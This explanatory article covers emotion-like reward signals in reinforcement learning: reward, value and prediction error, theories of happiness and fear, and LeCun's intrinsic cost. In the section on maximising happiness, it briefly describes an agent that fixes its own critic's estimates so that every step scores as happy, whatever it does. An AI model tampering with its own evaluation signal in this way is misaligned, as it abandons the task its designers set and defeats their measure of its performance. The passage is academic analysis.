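# Emotion-like reward signals for setting goals and evaluating actions in artificial agents

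## What do reward, value and emotion mean for an artificial agent?

Emotion-like reward signals are quantities that an artificial agent computes about itself and its situation, and that serve some of the functions of emotions in animals. An artificial agent is any program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Falling battery charge can function like hunger, a collision like pain, and a forecast of collisions like fear. Researchers build these signals to speed up learning, to let one agent manage several needs, to show people nearby what condition a robot is in, or to test psychological theories in a system simpler than a brain. Most of the work uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. "Emotion-like" describes what a signal does, and the engineering does not depend on whether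 any machine feels anything.

### Reward, value and prediction error

Picture a robot that carries parcels around an office complex. It has a battery, a list of addresses, and wheels that can run into people and doors. At each time step the robot is in some state: its position, its charge, the parcels on board, whatever its sensors show of the corridor ahead. It then takes an action, such as driving on, turning, waiting or heading for the charger. Its policy is the rule that links states to actions, usually by giving each action a probability. After every action comes a reward, which is a single number. Suppose the designers set it at +10 for delivering a parcel, −5 for a collision, −20 for a flat battery in mid-corridor, and 0 for everything else. (These numbers are invented, for easy arithmetic.)

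The rewards define the task. Training pushes the robot towards a larger total of those numbers and towards nothing else, so if the designers care about courtesy in doorways, they have to put it into the reward or do without. The total normally gives less weight to rewards that lie further off:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here G is the discounted return, r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ is the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a parcel that the robot will hand over on its third step adds 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to the return. γ also determines how much later penalties count. A flat battery on the twelfth step adds −6.3 to the return when γ is 0.9 and about −0.01 when γ is 0.5, so a robot with the lower γ has almost no reason to stop at the charger.

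The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts from state s and follows its policy. A state's value often differs from its immediate reward. Docking at the charger brings no reward, but it can have a high value because deliveries follow from it. An empty corridor with 3 per cent of charge left has a low value, although the agent has not yet received a penalty. Designers specify the rewards, but the agent has to estimate values from experience, using a part called the critic. Some critics estimate a value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a), which lets the agent compare its options without predicting where each one leads. "Critic" nearly always means the part that learns values, but *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), a survey of 52 papers, calls that part the "Adaptive Critic" and uses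 "Critic" for the source of the reward.

A critic learns by comparing its estimates before and after each step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the critic's estimate for the state the agent has just left, r is the reward it received on the way, and V(s′) is the estimate for the state it has reached, multiplied by the discount factor γ because that state lies one step later. The prediction error, or temporal-difference error, is δ (delta) = r + γV(s′) − V(s). It is positive if the step turned out better than the critic had estimated and negative if it turned out worse. The critic then moves V(s) a fraction of the way towards r + γV(s′), and this fraction is called the learning rate.

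When the robot is three steps from a delivery, V(s) = 8.1. If it drives one step closer, to a state worth 9, and receives no reward, then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, because everything went as predicted. If it instead turns the corner and finds the lobby door locked, the detour leaves it seven steps from the delivery, in a state worth about 5.3. The reward is still 0, but δ is about −3.3. Aapo Hyvärinen's chapter *Frustration due to reward prediction error* uses a similar case, a cleaning robot that finds a dusty room locked, to show that an error signal can respond to a setback long before any reward is due. Comparing only expected and received reward would miss the setback, since both are zero on that step.

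Such errors persist even once the critic is good. If the door is locked on one day in ten, the estimate for the state before the corner settles near 7.8. Every open door then produces an error of about +0.3, and every locked door produces one of about −3. This matters for the comparison with emotions because Moerland and colleagues stress that emotions, too, can persist in an agent after learning has converged.

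### Emotion, valence and appraisal

Psychologists have never agreed on one definition of emotion, but most current definitions share the same components. Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, describe emotions as short-lived central states that cause coordinated changes in experience, thought, behaviour and physiology. They are triggered when an individual appraises something that matters to its goals, needs or well-being. In their example, a hiker meets a grizzly bear and judges it to be dangerous. Her heart speeds up, her face tenses, her attention narrows, she gets ready to run, and she feels terror. Moods last longer than emotions, are weaker, and have no particular trigger.

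Valence is how good or bad a state is for the one in it, on a scale from negative to positive. Psychologists who describe emotions by dimensions usually pair valence with arousal, the level of activation. In this scheme, fear and anger are both negative and high in arousal, and critics point out that two dimensions separate such emotions poorly.

Appraisal theories do better here. An appraisal is a judgement of an event against one's goals, including how new and relevant the event is, whether it helps or hinders, and whether one can do anything about it. On this account, a person becomes angry when she judges an event harmful to her goals, holds somebody responsible, and feels she has at least some power over the situation. For the delivery robot, a locked lobby door is unexpected, relevant to the parcel, and manageable by another route. A locked broom cupboard may be just as unexpected,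 but it is irrelevant to the delivery. Moerland and colleagues note that appraisal theory describes the structure of emotions well but is weak at explaining where appraisals come from. Reinforcement learning can help explain this, because many appraisals are easy to compute from an agent's history. Novelty, for instance, can be measured by how rarely the agent has visited a state.

The hiker's emotion evaluates the bear as dangerous, prioritises it over the scenery and prepares the legs to run. These are the emotion's functions, and the terror is how it feels. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio used "emotions" for the bodily reactions that prepare adaptive behaviour and "feelings" for the mental representations of those bodily changes. *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* adopts his usage for animals. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, likewise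 treats emotions as functional states conceptually independent of conscious experience, without denying that animals have such experience. On his view, emotions control behaviour at a level between reflexes, which are too rigid, and deliberate action, which is too slow, and an engineer who wanted an artificial system to fill that gap would arrive at much the same features.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) make the same separation for machines in *Artificial Emotion*. They define artificial emotion as the technical integration of emotional states into an AI system's internal representations and decisions, and add that this does not directly imply human-like feeling. They are less careful when they suggest that the "eureka moments" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, may look like satisfaction or excitement. A surprising turn in a model's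 output is poor evidence that the model has an internal quantity that functions like an emotion.

Calling these signals emotions is open to objection even apart from the question of feeling. Adolphs does not count hunger or thirst as emotions, because they are not about anything in the environment. He also doubts that the brain's reward system is an emotion, and prefers to call it a general system for motivation and learning. By his standard, much of the robot literature on emotion is about motivation. Baciadonna and colleagues expect an emotional state to outlast its trigger, so a single prediction error (δ), which lasts one time step, does not meet their criteria either. A signal can serve one function of an emotion without serving the others, which is another reason "emotion-like" is the safer term.

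### From Simon's interrupt to emotional robots

The idea that an information processor needs something like emotion goes back to *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer programs lacked emotions and the human habit of serving many motives at once. Simon was writing about the human mind, which he took to be a serial processor that does roughly one thing at a time and keeps its other goals in a queue. Urgent matters can't wait in a queue, so he added an interrupt, a noticing process that runs alongside the current task and can set it aside. He proposed that this mechanism is emotion, and largely left feelings out of his account. He listed three sources of interruption, each with a counterpart in the delivery robot: a sudden outside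 event (someone steps out of a doorway), a bodily store running low (the battery), and an alarming association in memory (the corner where it last hit somebody). Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later placed Simon among the conflict theorists, who trace emotions to interruptions and clashes between goals. Robot builders began working on emotion in the 1990s. Moerland and colleagues credit much of the early interest to Cañamero (1997) and to Gadanho and Hallam (1998). They also describe Velásquez's pet robot Yuppy, which had six basic emotions and whose design later contributed to the social robot Kismet. Gadanho and Hallam's robot had variables for hunger, pain, restlessness and temperature, and derived happiness, sadness, fear and anger from them. Simon's emotions redirected attention, but this robot used positive emotion as its reward, a change that shaped much of the later work.

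### Three places where a signal can enter

An emotion-like signal can be part of an agent's reward, an estimate or error computed from rewards, or a regulator of the agent's priorities and learning. For example, the delivery robot could have a fear of collisions in any of these forms.

Suppose first that the designers add it to the reward. Each step's reward becomes the task reward plus an internal term, say −1 for every step the robot spends within half a metre of a moving person. Researchers call such a term an intrinsic reward when the agent computes it from its own state or learning rather than receiving it from the task. Adding the term changes the robot's goal, so it will take longer routes to avoid people even if it has never hit anyone. It may also stop working. A parcel on the eleventh step is worth about 3.5 at γ = 0.9, but ten crowded steps on the way subtract about 6.5, so on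 a single trip the best policy is to stay in an empty dock.

The designers could instead leave the rewards unchanged and define fear using quantities that the critic already computes. Moerland and colleagues describe a model by Salichs and Malfaz in which the fear attached to a state is the worst value the agent has recorded there. In other models, fear is an anticipated negative prediction error. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) equates happiness with the prediction error itself, though researchers dispute which quantity matches which emotion. These signals don't add new goals. If the designers stop penalising collisions, a fear based on anticipated errors fades as the critic relearns, but a fear based on the worst recorded value persists in the place where the robot once did badly.

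The critic's ordinary estimates can also produce emotional-looking behaviour on their own. Li and colleagues describe iCub humanoid robots that move less and more cautiously as their batteries run down. No programmer had labelled this behaviour as anxiety; it arose because an empty battery threatened the task. The delivery robot could learn the same caution from its −20. Anxious-looking behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a dedicated anxiety signal.

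When fear acts as a regulator, it leaves the rewards unchanged but alters how the agent acts on them or learns from them. It might halve the robot's speed in a crowded corridor, or suspend the delivery until the corridor clears, which is the kind of interrupt Simon described. Moerland and colleagues found robots that switch to a different behaviour when a frustration signal is high, and others in which emotions set the learning rate, the discount factor or the amount of randomness in the choice of actions. The pairings of emotions with parameters look rather arbitrary. Shi and colleagues tied fear to the learning rate, while Von Haugwitz and colleagues set the discount factor to one minus fear. Under that second rule, a delivery robot with fear at 0.5 would have γ = 0.5 and give almost no weight to a flat battery twelve steps ahead. Ignoring distant dangers may suit an agent escaping a predator,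 but it is a bad idea for one with a low battery.

Williams and colleagues trained two internal nodes to adjust a robot's navigation and named them only afterwards, instead of deciding by hand which emotion each signal stood for. One node responded to progress and control and made the robot drive faster, so they called it "happy". The other responded to pain and novelty and made the robot drive slower, so they called it "fear". Moerland and colleagues single this out as the approach to follow. Its advantage is that each name is based on what the signal does after training.

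### Signals that only observers see

Many artificial emotions have no effect on the agent's learning or choices. This is true of the delivery robot if it shows a worried face whenever its charge drops below 20 per cent, but nothing else in its software uses that fact. Moerland and colleagues call this an epiphenomenon and classify a sizeable group of models this way, including one of their own. In *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence*, Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish an internal affective state, which modulates learning and decisions, from the expression of emotion in text, speech or a face. Of the 298 studies in their survey, 30 per cent were mainly about expression, 32 per cent were about recognising emotion in people, and only 25 per cent dealt with emotions inside the agent.

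A display of emotion can still be useful, since a passer-by who sees the worried face may carry the robot to its charger. It can also slow people down. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamacher and colleagues in which people rated a robot that apologised and showed emotion as more personable than a neutral version, but took significantly longer to finish the task with it.

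## Does an emotion correspond to a reward, a value estimate or a prediction error?

A designer who wants a robot to act on joy, or merely to show it, has to pick a number inside the agent to stand for joy. Three obvious candidates in reinforcement learning are the reward r, the value estimate V(s) and the prediction error δ, which can have very different values for the same event.

Suppose the delivery robot's critic puts its present state at V(s) = 5. The robot drops a letter into a tray, receives a reward of 2, and arrives in a state with an estimated value of 4. With γ = 0.9, the prediction error is

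δ = 2 + 0.9 × 4 − 5 = 0.6

so the step went slightly better than the critic had expected. If the robot repeats the step every day with a learning rate of one half, V(s) rises to 5.3, then to 5.45, and settles at 5.6. The error shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15 and ends at 0, although the robot still receives 2 each time. If the letter goes missing one morning and nothing else changes, the error is 0 + 3.6 − 5.6 = −2.

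| Quantity | First time | After learning | Letter missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, r | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Value, V(s) | 5 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Prediction error, δ | 0.6 | 0 | −2 |

Responses to a repeated stimulus weaken, which psychologists call habituation. Of the reward, the value estimate and the prediction error, only the prediction error shrinks as a reward becomes familiar. It also turns negative when the familiar reward fails to arrive. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) illustrates this with a person who gives someone flowers and gets a smile in return. The joy fades with repetition, and a missing smile then causes distress. The prediction error is therefore a promising model of joy, but a poor model of pain, because a stone in the shoe still hurts on the hundredth step, when the walker fully expects it.

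### Emotion as reward

The simplest version of the reward reading equates pleasure with r above zero and pain with r below zero. One online essay is titled "Emotions = Reward Functions". The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls takes a more careful view in *A biased activation theory of the cognitive and attentional modulation of emotion* (2013), where he defines emotions as states elicited by rewards and punishers. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will escape from or avoid. For example, praise produces happiness, and the sound of a fast-approaching bus produces fear. Rolls's review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) explains the variety of emotions by further factors, including the kind and intensity of the reward or punisher and whether the animal can do anything about it.

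Rolls also includes frustration when an expected reward is omitted and relief when a punisher fails to arrive. The reward r alone can't represent these cases. When the letter is missing, the robot's reward is 0, the same as on any stretch of corridor where no letter was due. To distinguish the two, the agent must compare the reward with an expectation, and that comparison is most of what δ computes.

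Broekens has two further objections to the reward reading. Natural rewards come in particular kinds, such as sugar or gentle touch, but joy is the same emotion whether it is over money or a holiday. Also, someone who starts with nothing and wins half a million ends up with as much money as someone who starts with a million and loses half, yet they feel very different. He treats pain and hunger as sensations that feed into emotions but are not emotions themselves, so the stone in the shoe falls outside his theory and is not a counterexample to it. This classification helps his case, but it is also fairly close to how people use the words.

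### Adding a constant to every reward

The sign of a reward cannot on its own separate pleasure from pain. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that present-day reinforcement learners deserve a very small degree of moral consideration. He points out that adding a large enough constant to every reward makes them all positive and leaves the agent's behaviour identical. If negative rewards were pain, a designer could abolish a robot's pain just by adding the constant.

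The proof is short. In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward changes the value of a state to

V_new(s) = V(s) + c + γc + γ²c + … = V(s) + c/(1 − γ)

Every state gains the same amount, so every comparison between options comes out as before and the best policy stays the same. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) includes a proof sketch of this result, and of the similar one for multiplying all rewards by a positive number. The prediction error does not change either:

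δ_new = (r + c) + γ(V(s′) + c/(1 − γ)) − (V(s) + c/(1 − γ)) = δ + c − c = δ

If c = −10 in the letter example, the reward becomes −8 and the two values become −95 and −96. The error is −8 + 0.9 × (−96) + 95 = 0.6, as before. Someone who went by the sign of the reward would now call the step painful, even though the error still indicates a mild success.

This holds once the critic has adjusted to the change. If the designer subtracts 10 overnight, the first error the next morning is 0.6 − 10 = −9.4, and large negative errors continue until the critic has relearned its values. The critic's initial estimates also affect learning. If they all start at 0, they are too high when rewards are negative and too low when rewards are positive. Estimates that are too high make an agent explore more, so two robots with the same best policy may learn it differently.

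The argument fails when a task can end. Over k steps the constant adds c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), which depends on k, and the agent can often influence k. Suppose the robot is one step from its last delivery, worth 10, and the task ends there. Delivering is better than driving in circles for 0. If 5 is added to every reward, delivering brings 15, but driving in circles forever brings 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so the best policy is never to deliver. A negative constant has the opposite effect and gives the agent a reason to finish quickly, by whatever means. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) used this effect in a landing task where ending the episode usually meant success, keeping all rewards at or below zero so that the agent would not delay landing.

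The sign of the reward matters in such tasks because the agent receives 0 once an episode ends. If its rewards are negative until then, the agent does better to end the episode early. This is closer to what people mean by a bad state than a negative reward in an endless task is, but it still depends on the choice to count the time after the episode as 0. If the designer kept adding the constant after the end, it would again have no effect on which actions are best.

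### Emotion as value

Adding a constant c to every reward also causes a problem for defining fear as a negative V(s), because it raises every value by c/(1 − γ), which can make them all positive without changing what the robot does. In their survey, Moerland and colleagues note that this shift affects models of emotion based on values but not those based on prediction errors.

Interpreting emotion as a value estimate is still attractive because hope and fear concern the future, and V(s) estimates future reward. Moerland and colleagues trace this idea back to Bozinovski (1982), who treated emotion as expected cumulative reward, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever have each compared emotions with such predictions. But someone waiting for an exam result can feel hope and fear together, which V(s) can't represent because a single number cannot be both positive and negative. Broekens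 and Baarslag (2014), in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, therefore split V(s) into hope, V₊(s), which comes from paths leading to rewards, and fear, V₋(s), which comes from paths leading to punishments.

Broekens and Baarslag tested this on simulated gamblers, running 5,000 agents in each condition for 5,000 actions each. Each agent moved through a T-shaped maze where one arm always gave a reward of 0.2. The other arm gave −0.2 nine times in ten and 0.8 the tenth time, an average of −0.1. Some agents updated their values using the true odds. Others updated them as if each action would always produce its best possible outcome, and these agents came to prefer the arm with the negative average.

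Their V₋(s) grew as the losses mounted, so the split formula implies that compulsive gamblers feel fear before a bet. The simpler formula, under which fear is −V(s) whenever V(s) is negative, implies that they feel none, since their overall estimate of the gamble is positive. Gamblers could be asked whether they feel this fear, which is an unusual way to compare two formulas in this literature. Broekens and Baarslag acknowledge that data from real gamblers could count against their choice.

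By 2018 Broekens no longer held that an emotion corresponds to a value estimate. Value estimates converge as an agent learns, and the value they converge to can be large. If fear were a value estimate, an agent that fully knew its surroundings would keep fearing them at the same level forever, whereas people lose their fear of what they know well.

### Happiness as prediction error

Daswani and Leike approached the matter from the other end, by listing what a definition of happiness ought to satisfy. Replacing every reward r by cr + d, with c positive, should make no essential difference. Happiness should depend only on information the agent has. It should be possible to compare the happiness of different agents, and the definition should fit data about people. They settled on

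happiness = r + γV̂(h′) − V̂(h)

where h is everything the agent has experienced up to this step, h′ is the same history one step later, and the hat marks an estimate. If the current state contains everything relevant about the past, this is the ordinary δ.

When the critic's estimates come from a consistent set of expectations, the formula splits into two parts:

happiness = (r − expected r) + γ(V̂(h′) − expected V̂(h′))

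Daswani and Leike call the first bracket payout and the second good news. In their example, an airline passenger receives a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall. In their variation, she had expected a crash all along, so the announcement changes little and she counts as happy because of the drink. Few people would call a doomed passenger happy. The definition's drawback is that it makes low expectations a source of happiness, however grim the situation.

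The definition also implies that an agent with a correct value function has an expected happiness of zero. At the unreliable lobby door, for example, the robot's many small positive errors and its occasional large negative one average to zero. If the robot were moved to a building with twice as many parcels, its happiness would rise briefly and then return to zero. Daswani and Leike connect this with the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people to drift back towards their usual level of happiness after a big win or a bad accident. They admit that their definition does not explain why people's usual levels differ.

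Their definition also implies that agents which learn about one policy while following another tend to be unhappy. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of the best policy while the agent still takes some random actions to explore. On average, the outcome of a random action is worse than V(s), the estimated value of the state under the best policy. SARSA estimates the value of the policy the agent follows, including the random actions, so Daswani and Leike conclude that it is the happier of the two. But the error that Q-learning uses for its updates compares the outcome with Q(s, a), the estimate for the action the agent took. Once that estimate is right, the error averages zero even for a bad action. Whether the agent counts as unhappy therefore depends on which prediction error is used, and its behaviour doesn't show which one is correct.

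Only the sign of happiness can be compared between agents, not its size either, because doubling all of a robot's rewards doubles its prediction errors without making it any better off. Daswani and Leike suggest a partial remedy in which one agent evaluates another's experience using its own critic, much as a person imagines being in someone else's position. Two agents with different expectations may then each conclude that the other is happier.

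### Why maximising happiness is not maximising reward

It would be natural to assume that an agent which maximised its prediction errors would also collect plenty of reward. With a critic that never changed, this would even be true. In the discounted sum of errors each value estimate cancels against the next, which leaves

δ₁ + γδ₂ + γ²δ₃ + … = G − V(s₀)

where G is the discounted return and s₀ is the starting state. A frozen critic makes V(s₀) a fixed number, so whatever maximises one side maximises the other.

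The two goals diverge because critics learn. An agent that seeks reward will keep dropping letters for 2 each. An agent that seeks positive errors gets 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and so on from the same step, about 1.2 in total. It would then have to keep finding other things that its critic underrates, and would neglect any source of reward that had become reliable.

The agent might also change the critic. Daswani and Leike show that if an agent fixes every value estimate below r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the worst possible reward, its happiness is positive on every step. For the delivery robot, the worst reward is −20 and the threshold is −200. If every estimate is fixed at −210, the error is r + 21, so an idle minute in the corridor scores 21 and even a flat battery scores 1. The robot would always be happy and would have no reason to act sensibly. Daswani and Leike say an agent that tries to maximise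 its own happiness is no longer a reinforcement learner, and suggest keeping the algorithm fixed and asking what kind of environment would make it happy.

### Joy, distress, hope and fear

Broekens extends the prediction-error reading to emotions about the future. Joy is a positive prediction error and distress is a negative one, so hope is anticipated joy and fear is anticipated distress. To anticipate them, the agent needs a model of its environment, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The agent uses this model to simulate a step and computes the prediction error that the step would produce.

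He describes his six-year-old son climbing rocks without fear, and then his badly frightened wife holding the boy at the edge of a ravine. The climbing was more dangerous, but the boy could not imagine falling as his mother could. The order in which emotions develop fits this account. Babies show distress in their first months, but researchers usually report fear only from about seven or eight months, when infants have begun to anticipate.

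For the delivery robot, imagining a locked door produces a large negative error and imagining an open door produces a small positive one, so the robot has something to fear and something to hope for at the same corner. V(s) alone could not represent both. The two errors persist after learning because the door remains unpredictable. If the door were always locked, the critic's estimate would already reflect that, leaving nothing to fear.

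Disappointment and relief also require memory. As the winning numbers on a lottery ticket come up one by one, the holder's value estimate rises, and each rise is a small joy. A wrong last number wipes out all these gains at once, and she is disappointed because she can compare the result with what she remembers expecting. Broekens thinks that animals that can imagine the future but can't make this comparison would feel only distress.

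Simulations by Moerland, Broekens and Jonker gave the theory some support. Agents anticipated a walk along a slippery cliff. Their fear was stronger when they assumed they had less control, simulated more possible futures or were closer to the edge, as psychologists find in people. The agreement is encouraging, but an agent that imagines more falls will register more negative errors almost by construction.

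Dread of an event that is sure to happen is harder for Broekens's theory to explain. A patient with a painful operation on Friday may dread it all week, knowing that it will happen and how much it will hurt. If her expectations already fully account for it, his theory implies that she has no fear left. But V₋(s), the quantity he abandoned, would stay high until Friday.

Broekens claims that all emotions are manifestations of prediction errors, but his definition of emotion excludes surprise, rage, sexual drive and moods. Those exclusions make the claim easier to defend but less informative. He also holds that a program that computes joy as he defines it only simulates an emotion, just as a simulated storm makes no rain.

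### What people report

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) had 26 volunteers in a brain scanner make 150 choices between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the volunteers answered "How happy are you right now?" by moving a slider, scored from 0 to 100. On average, their money grew from £20 to £28.51, while their happiness went from 60 to 54, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

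The equation that best fitted the ratings was

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over the trials j up to the present trial t. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. EV is the expected value of the gamble, if they gambled, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the gamble's outcome minus its expected value. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how strongly each affects the rating, and w₀ is the person's baseline. Here γ is a forgetting factor that reduces the weight of past trials. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago counted for 8 per cent as much as a pound won just now. The model explained 47 per cent of the variation in a typical person's ratings.

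All three weights were positive, and expected value had a smaller weight than prediction error. Daswani and Leike list the standardised weights as 0.35 and 0.8 respectively. Expectations therefore affect happiness twice. Raising a gamble's expected value by one unit adds 0.35 to happiness when the person chooses it and subtracts 0.8 when the result appears, so for any given result, higher expectations leave the person less happy. When Rutledge and colleagues hid some of the outcomes from 21 further volunteers, expectations raised happiness even on trials with hidden outcomes.

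A strict defender of the prediction-error reading could argue that the expectation terms are prediction errors too, since a generous offer is better than the average offer. The equation also differs from a single δ in that it adds up past errors, giving older ones less weight. This helps answer the objection that a single error is too brief to be an emotion. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, likewise explain mood by the cumulative impact of unexpected outcomes.

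Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a 30-trial version on their phones. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues later ran a preregistered replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), which mostly confirmed the findings, according to FORRT's atlas of replications. The phone data are much less useful for deciding between the rival readings. Daswani and Leike tested their own definition on the phone data and got an average correlation of 0.56 with reported happiness. Rutledge's model reached 0.60, but a model that treated happiness as accumulated reward reached 0.59. The expected reward in this game was close to zero, so subtracting it from the reward changed little, and the two readings make nearly the same predictions.

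Blain and Rutledge (2020) ran a sharper test in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points a win by each car was worth, a number chosen at random for each race, but players had to learn from experience which car was likelier to win. This let the study separate two prediction errors. The first was the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the estimated chance of winning, and the second was the points received minus the points expected. Happiness followed the first error far more closely, both when one car stayed the favourite throughout and when the favourite changed every 20 races. Only the first error was useful for learning, because the points on offer in one race didn't help predict those in the next.

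This favours the view that happiness has to do with learning, but it counts against Daswani and Leike's proposal that happiness is an error measured in reward. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* contrasts the gambling results, where people enjoy having been too pessimistic, with studies of perception, where they seem to enjoy predicting correctly. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026), participants' happiness also rose with their partner's winnings, though less closely than with their own.

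### An error signal for a human teacher

A prediction error can be worth displaying even if it is not an emotion. People who teach a robot often misjudge what is going on inside it, because an agent may be learning a great deal while it visibly fails. "It didn't learn anything", wrote one observer in a set of 816 statements about learning agents. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, designed a signal to correct this impression. They call it Insight, after the human "Aha!" moment, and define it as the average size of the last N prediction errors, ignoring their signs:

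Insight(t) = (|δₜ₋₁| + |δₜ₋₂| + … + |δₜ₋ₙ|) / N

They tested it with N = 5 on a simulated cleaning robot in an 8 by 8 grid. The robot earned 0.5 for each of two patches of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 whenever it broke a vase. Over 300 episodes, repeated with five random seeds, Insight was highest early on, with large peaks before the robot had visibly begun to collect more reward. Later, the robot appeared to be repeating a finished route, but Insight showed that it was still learning. The peak moved backwards from the exit towards the start as the critic passed the value of the exit back along the route.

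The vases produced by far the highest average readings, and these did not fade. Hilpert and colleagues call this a "trauma" pattern but warn against taking the word literally. The pattern arises because the critic corrects only a tenth of an error at each visit, and a robot that has learned to avoid vases seldom returns to them. Even ten collisions with the same vase would leave about 35 per cent of the original error.

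Insight does not affect how the robot learns or acts. It is meant to show a teacher when to be patient, but Hilpert and colleagues have not yet tested it with human teachers. Because the formula drops the sign, Insight does not distinguish good surprises from bad ones. Broekens's 2018 definition requires an emotion to be positive or negative, so by that definition Insight would be closer to surprise than to an emotion. This matters little for its intended use, because a teacher who wants to know how much the robot is learning has little need of the sign.

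### Matching each emotion to a quantity

Different emotions may correspond to different quantities. In *Emotions as Computations*, a review of computational accounts, Emanuel and Eldar (2023) argue that emotions perform three classes of computation, which evaluate states, actions and uncertain prospects. Pleasure and pain evaluate outcomes, while happiness and sadness help a person learn to predict them. Frustration and contentment inform a person's own actions, and anger and gratitude inform the actions of others. Desire and hope help people plan for uncertain outcomes they want, and fear and anxiety help them avoid those they don't want. On this account, the examples of the stone in the shoe and the habituated treat don't conflict, because pain and happiness have different functions. *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines* (2024) also uses more than one quantity, with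 the agent learning its emotions from reward signals and predicted future values together.

A scheme with more categories will fit more cases, so it needs stricter tests. Broekens, in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, complains that researchers have attached emotional labels to signals without agreed grounds. For example, one model measures an agent's sense of control by the difference in value between its present state and the next, but the gap in value between the best and worst possible next states would be just as plausible a measure. He proposes shared benchmark tasks in which a signal has to reproduce known effects before it is given an emotional label. A signal labelled fear, for instance, should fade after the agent has repeatedly passed through safely.

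By that standard, each reading explains some emotions better than others. Reward explains why some pains persist however well one expects them, and why the pleasure of food differs from that of warmth. It cannot explain disappointment, and its zero point is arbitrary in an endless task. Prediction error explains disappointment, why joy fades, and why growing wealth adds little happiness, but it has trouble explaining dread and steady cheerfulness. Value suits lasting conditions. Broekens himself writes that a world full of rewards would feel very comfortable even after the joy in it had faded, and that comfort looks much more like a high V(s) than an error of zero.

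Anger and guilt require an agent to represent who was responsible for an outcome, which a reward, value estimate or prediction error doesn't record. The prediction error at the lobby door is −3 whether the lock jammed or a caretaker locked it out of spite. Broekens suggests that an angry person passes a negative error on to whoever she blames, and that guilt is the corresponding correction in the person blamed, which makes him less likely to repeat the action.

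## How can an agent choose an action by predicting its own future well-being?

An agent can test an action in simulation before it takes the action in the corridor, provided it can predict the results with a model of its environment, or world model. If the agent can also estimate how comfortable each predicted state would be, it can choose the action with the best prospects. The procedure has five steps, and the agent repeats them every time it acts:

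1. It proposes one or more sequences of actions.
2. Its world model predicts the states that each sequence would produce.
3. It scores the predicted states and adds up the scores.
4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then observes the result and plans again.
5. It compares the outcome with the critic's forecast and corrects the critic.

Control engineers have used a similar method, called model-predictive control, for decades. The controller carries out only the first action of each plan because the rest may soon be out of date. If somebody steps out of a doorway, a delivery robot should not continue on a route it chose when the corridor was empty.

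### LeCun's measure of discomfort

The scoring step is where something like emotion comes in. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed that an agent should score each state by its own discomfort, which he calls energy. Lower is better, so discomfort is a reward with its sign reversed. It has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) is the intrinsic cost, or the immediate discomfort of being in state s. The designers set it, and the agent can't change it. For a robot, it might include excessive force on a joint, dangerous heat and low energy reserves. LeCun would also allow social terms, such as discomfort at a nearby person's pain. TC(s) is the trainable cost, LeCun's version of the critic, which predicts future intrinsic costs.

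To train the critic, the agent keeps a memory of past states, their times and their intrinsic costs. In the simplest scheme, the critic looks up an old state and the intrinsic cost recorded k steps later, then adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference between forecast and record:

(IC(s at time t + k) − TC(s at time t))²

Suppose the robot drove away from its charger with 8 per cent charge left, and its battery went flat ten steps later. With k = 10, the critic learns to predict discomfort when the robot drives away at 8 per cent, although nothing is wrong yet. LeCun also allows the critic to predict a discounted sum of later costs, which is V(s) with its sign reversed. The memory can hold imagined states too, so the robot could learn to avoid flat batteries it has only simulated, but it would also learn any mistakes in its world model.

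LeCun's planner adds up C(s) over all the simulated steps. This can count the same discomfort twice, once in the critic's forecast and again when the simulation reaches it. A common alternative in reinforcement learning is to add up only the immediate discomfort at each step and use the critic's forecast only for the last state.

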